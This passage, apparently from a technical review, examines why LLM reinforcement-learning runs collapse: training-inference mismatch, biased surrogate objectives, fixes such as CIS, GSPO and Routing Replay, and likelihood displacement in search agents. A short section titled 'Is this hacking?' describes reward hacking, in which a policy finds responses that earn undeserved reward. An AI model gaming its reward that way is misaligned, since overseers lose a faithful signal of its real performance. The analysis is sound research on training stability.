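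*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, generation software whose probabilities match those of the training software bit for bit. VeXact shares the training software's model code and uses batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order however many requests the hardware is processing. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B twice on the DAPO problems, once with VeXact and once with the standard generation program, vLLM.

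| Generation software | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. This is good evidence that mismatch alone can cause a correctness collapse. Both runs used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping, so a collapse does not require token-level clipping.

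Whether mismatch in turn causes more mismatch remains untested. Switching a deteriorating run to matched software would help test this. If the run recovered, continuing mismatch had been sustaining the decline. If it kept getting worse, the damage was already in the parameters or came from somewhere else.

### Is this hacking?

In this case, the verifier marks wrong answers as wrong throughout, and the reward falls along with accuracy, as it did in the vLLM run. An engineer could therefore see the failure on the training curve. In ordinary reward hacking, the curve hides the failure because the policy finds responses that earn more reward than they deserve.

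Dong and colleagues locate the hacking in the objective instead. As evidence, they approximate the extra term by the sum of the advantages on improbable tokens, which rose during training in a run that gave those tokens double weight. Improbable tokens were therefore appearing more often in better-than-average responses, or less often in worse ones. This is consistent with pursuit of a hidden goal, but they didn't test whether the rise caused the mismatch or the loss of accuracy.

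The experiment with a weight of zero also fits poorly with a specific exploit. Tripling the weight of improbable tokens and setting it to zero create opposite incentives, yet both increased the mismatch. A flawed reward usually moves the policy towards whatever it over-rewards. Here, distortion in either direction seems to move the model into a region where the two programs differ more.

"Biased objective" is therefore a more accurate name than "hacking". The failure meets the test given at the start for a faulty surrogate, because it persists with a perfect verifier and should disappear if the optimiser follows the gradient of expected reward exactly. It counts as optimisation breakdown, one of the four kinds of collapse. The lay summary of *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* describes the problem as hidden preferences in the objective, which avoids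 implying that the policy is cheating.

### Dense models collapse too

Dong and colleagues found that mismatch grew much less in a dense model with 7 billion parameters. Over the same range of updates, it rose 2% in the dense model, from 0.0106 to 0.0108, and 88% in the mixture-of-experts model, from 0.0142 to 0.0266. Dong and colleagues used a dense model that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and they used different problems for it, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference. Tripling the weight of improbable tokens made the mismatch grow and accuracy fall in the dense model as well.

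Other dense models have collapsed without any deliberate distortion. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools while reasoning. Training improved steadily, then the gradients exploded. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Liu, Li and colleagues tried standard remedies without success and came to blame the mismatch. They have since revised the article to limit its claims to what the runs support.

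The VeXact researchers saw a slower decline when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, another dense model, using GRPO. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. Estimates of the KL divergence between the current and older policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so an engineer relying on them would have missed the early decline.

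In that run, the training software recalculated the older policy's probabilities, as is common practice. Using the probabilities recorded by the generation software instead avoided the final crash, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. This change corrects the denominator of GRPO's ratio, but the numerator still comes from the training software. The optimiser therefore improves the training software's version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry over to the generation software's version, which produces the responses. In the first 10 steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none when VeXact was used.

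Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* and argue that training should aim to improve the inference policy, which is the one developers deploy.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead attributes the growth in mismatch to the optimisation process, which depends on where the model is in parameter space. It reports that smaller updates suppress the mismatch, and proposes lowering the learning rate during training. This is compatible with the biased-objective account, since smaller updates would also slow any drift that a bias causes. A run with a small learning rate and a biased objective would distinguish the two accounts if it stayed stable after covering the same distance in parameter space.

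### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

Some fixes reduce the mismatch's effect on the update without removing the mismatch. Yu and colleagues compared several of these fixes on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
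| Starting model | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio, no cap | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

IcePop drops tokens whose mismatch ratio falls outside a fixed range. FP16 is a number format with 11 significant binary digits instead of eight, which makes rounding eight times finer. CIS is the researchers' own method. It caps m at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), so the cap is about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.02 for one at 0.99. (A small adjustment loosens the cap for tokens that are almost certain.)

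None of the uncorrected runs ended below the starting model on average, so the table compares methods in ordinary training and doesn't show which of them prevent collapse. Most of the gaps on the two newer models are also about as large as the variation between seeds.

Their experiments with badly chosen caps are more relevant to collapse. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the weight of 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% for CIS, but average accuracy fell from the starting model's 28.9% to 8.9%. A variant that raised small ratios as well as limiting large ones ended at 6.0%. Yu and colleagues attribute the tight cap's failure to its heavier effect on improbable tokens. These results support the claim that systematic reweighting can wreck a model, and show that a method meant to correct the objective can distort it further.

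In the VeXact experiments, the best correction combined TIS with a rule that rejected whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Training with this correction closely tracked the run with no mismatch. But the thresholds would be hard to choose without such a reference run, and rejecting responses discards some useful data.

GSPO's proponents attribute its stability to averaging, but averaging alone gives less protection than they suggest because the clipping limits are very narrow. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), the probability of a whole response changes little when the router switches experts for some tokens. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) adds that the ratio stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch. Dong and colleagues, however, set the limits at 0.03% below 1 and 0.04% above it. In an 8,000-token response, one token with a ratio of 10 moves the average by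 0.03%, so the ratio is stable only if most of the changes cancel.

The clipping may matter more. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a close variant of GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

Other fixes reduce the disagreement at its source. An earlier technique, Routing Replay, records which experts the older policy used and makes the current policy use the same ones when calculating the ratio. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO needed Routing Replay to converge normally on a mixture-of-experts model, although the technique requires extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn. Rollout Routing Replay (R3) instead records which experts the generation software used and uses the same ones in the training software.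 *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which introduced R3, identifies mismatched expert choices as the main source of instability in these models.

R3 does not always visibly affect the reward. *Relax* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that it reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without it. R3 may do little for a run that is already stable. The time it adds depends on the software, with each step taking 32% longer in the verl library and 1.9% longer in Relax.

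Mixture-of-experts models do not always need special treatment. Verma's first GRPO run on such a model collapsed at step 10, with the reward stuck near −0.95, and Verma then trained successfully using GSPO. A later GRPO run on the same model stayed healthy for all 50 steps. Verma concludes that the risk depends on the training settings and the length of the run.

### Biases that remain when the probabilities agree

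Even with perfectly matched software, training would still optimise a surrogate. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) analyse ten GRPO-style methods and find further gaps between the formula and the reward.

If every response in a group begins with the same words, the advantages on those words should cancel, because they sum to zero. GRPO's division by length prevents this. Suppose that a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens start identically and have advantages of +1 and −1. The shared opening then gets a net weight of 1/100 − 1/1,000 = +0.009, so training encourages it. If the correct response is the longer one, the net weight is −0.009 and training discourages the same opening.

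AdamW, the standard optimiser, divides each parameter's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size. Multiplying every reward by 100 therefore leaves the updates almost unchanged, provided there is no KL penalty and the small constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible. With a KL penalty, the same change makes the reward much stronger relative to the penalty.

AdamW's momentum also weakens clipping. When clipping removes a token's gradient, the average of earlier gradients keeps moving the parameters. With Fontana and colleagues' example settings, the first step after clipping is still about 92% as large as the last step before it, and the fifth is about two-thirds as large, assuming no new gradient arrives from other tokens. In Dong and colleagues' GRPO runs, clipping affected fewer than 0.4% of tokens, so gradients from the rest would strongly influence the direction of the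 update. Fontana and colleagues' analysis shows that clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves, but it doesn't show that overshooting causes collapse.

The surrogate's value cannot reveal these problems either. On the first update after sampling, with length division and no KL penalty, the advantages cancel and the value is exactly zero, regardless of the policy's quality.

### When correct answers become less likely

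Another failure starts with the penalties for wrong answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They found that the probability of correct responses often stagnated or fell, even though GRPO is meant to raise it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

Penalising a token lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability. The reduction is nine times as large for a token at 0.1 as for one at 0.9, so penalising improbable wrong responses has a large effect. If the model's internal representations of these responses closely resemble those of correct responses, the correct ones lose probability too.

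Search agents are especially vulnerable because their wrong answers often start with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalised those searches for mistakes made later. Text returned by the search tool also made the model less confident in what it wrote next, and the effect grew with each round of searching.

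The decline had three phases in the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail. At first, the probability of correct responses stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. The probability then dropped sharply, entropy rose and the gradients exploded. The researchers call this a death spiral because less probable responses produce larger gradients, which lower the probabilities further. They also measured the effect of a single update on each of a small set of training questions. In the last phase, correct responses became less probable on more than half of these questions.

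To test the explanation, they added a penalty for lowering the probability of responses with an advantage of zero or more. The penalty applies only when the total probability of an action, such as a search query, has fallen, and only to the tokens that caused the fall.

| Strength of the penalty | Result for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collapse around step 200 |
| 0.01 | Collapse around step 220 |
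| 0.2 | No collapse in the 500 steps shown |

All four Qwen2.5 models tested collapsed within 300 steps under plain GRPO, and the penalty stabilised all four. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% exact-match accuracy, compared with 35.0% for the best checkpoint that an earlier project saved before its GRPO run collapsed. GSPO also collapsed on this task, so clipping whole responses does not always prevent collapse.

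The effect of the penalty's strength is good evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse. But such a penalty also keeps the policy closer to its previous version, which might stabilise training for other reasons.

Deng and colleagues argue that mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not explain why PPO is comparatively stable on similar tasks. The two mechanisms could still reinforce each other. If one program gives a token twice the odds that the other does, the token's ratio changes by 1% at a probability of 0.99 and by 50% at a probability of 0.5, according to Yu and colleagues' formula. The same numerical mismatch would therefore have a larger effect as the policy assigns lower probabilities to its own responses. Repeating the search experiments with matched software would show how much of the collapse remains without the mismatch.
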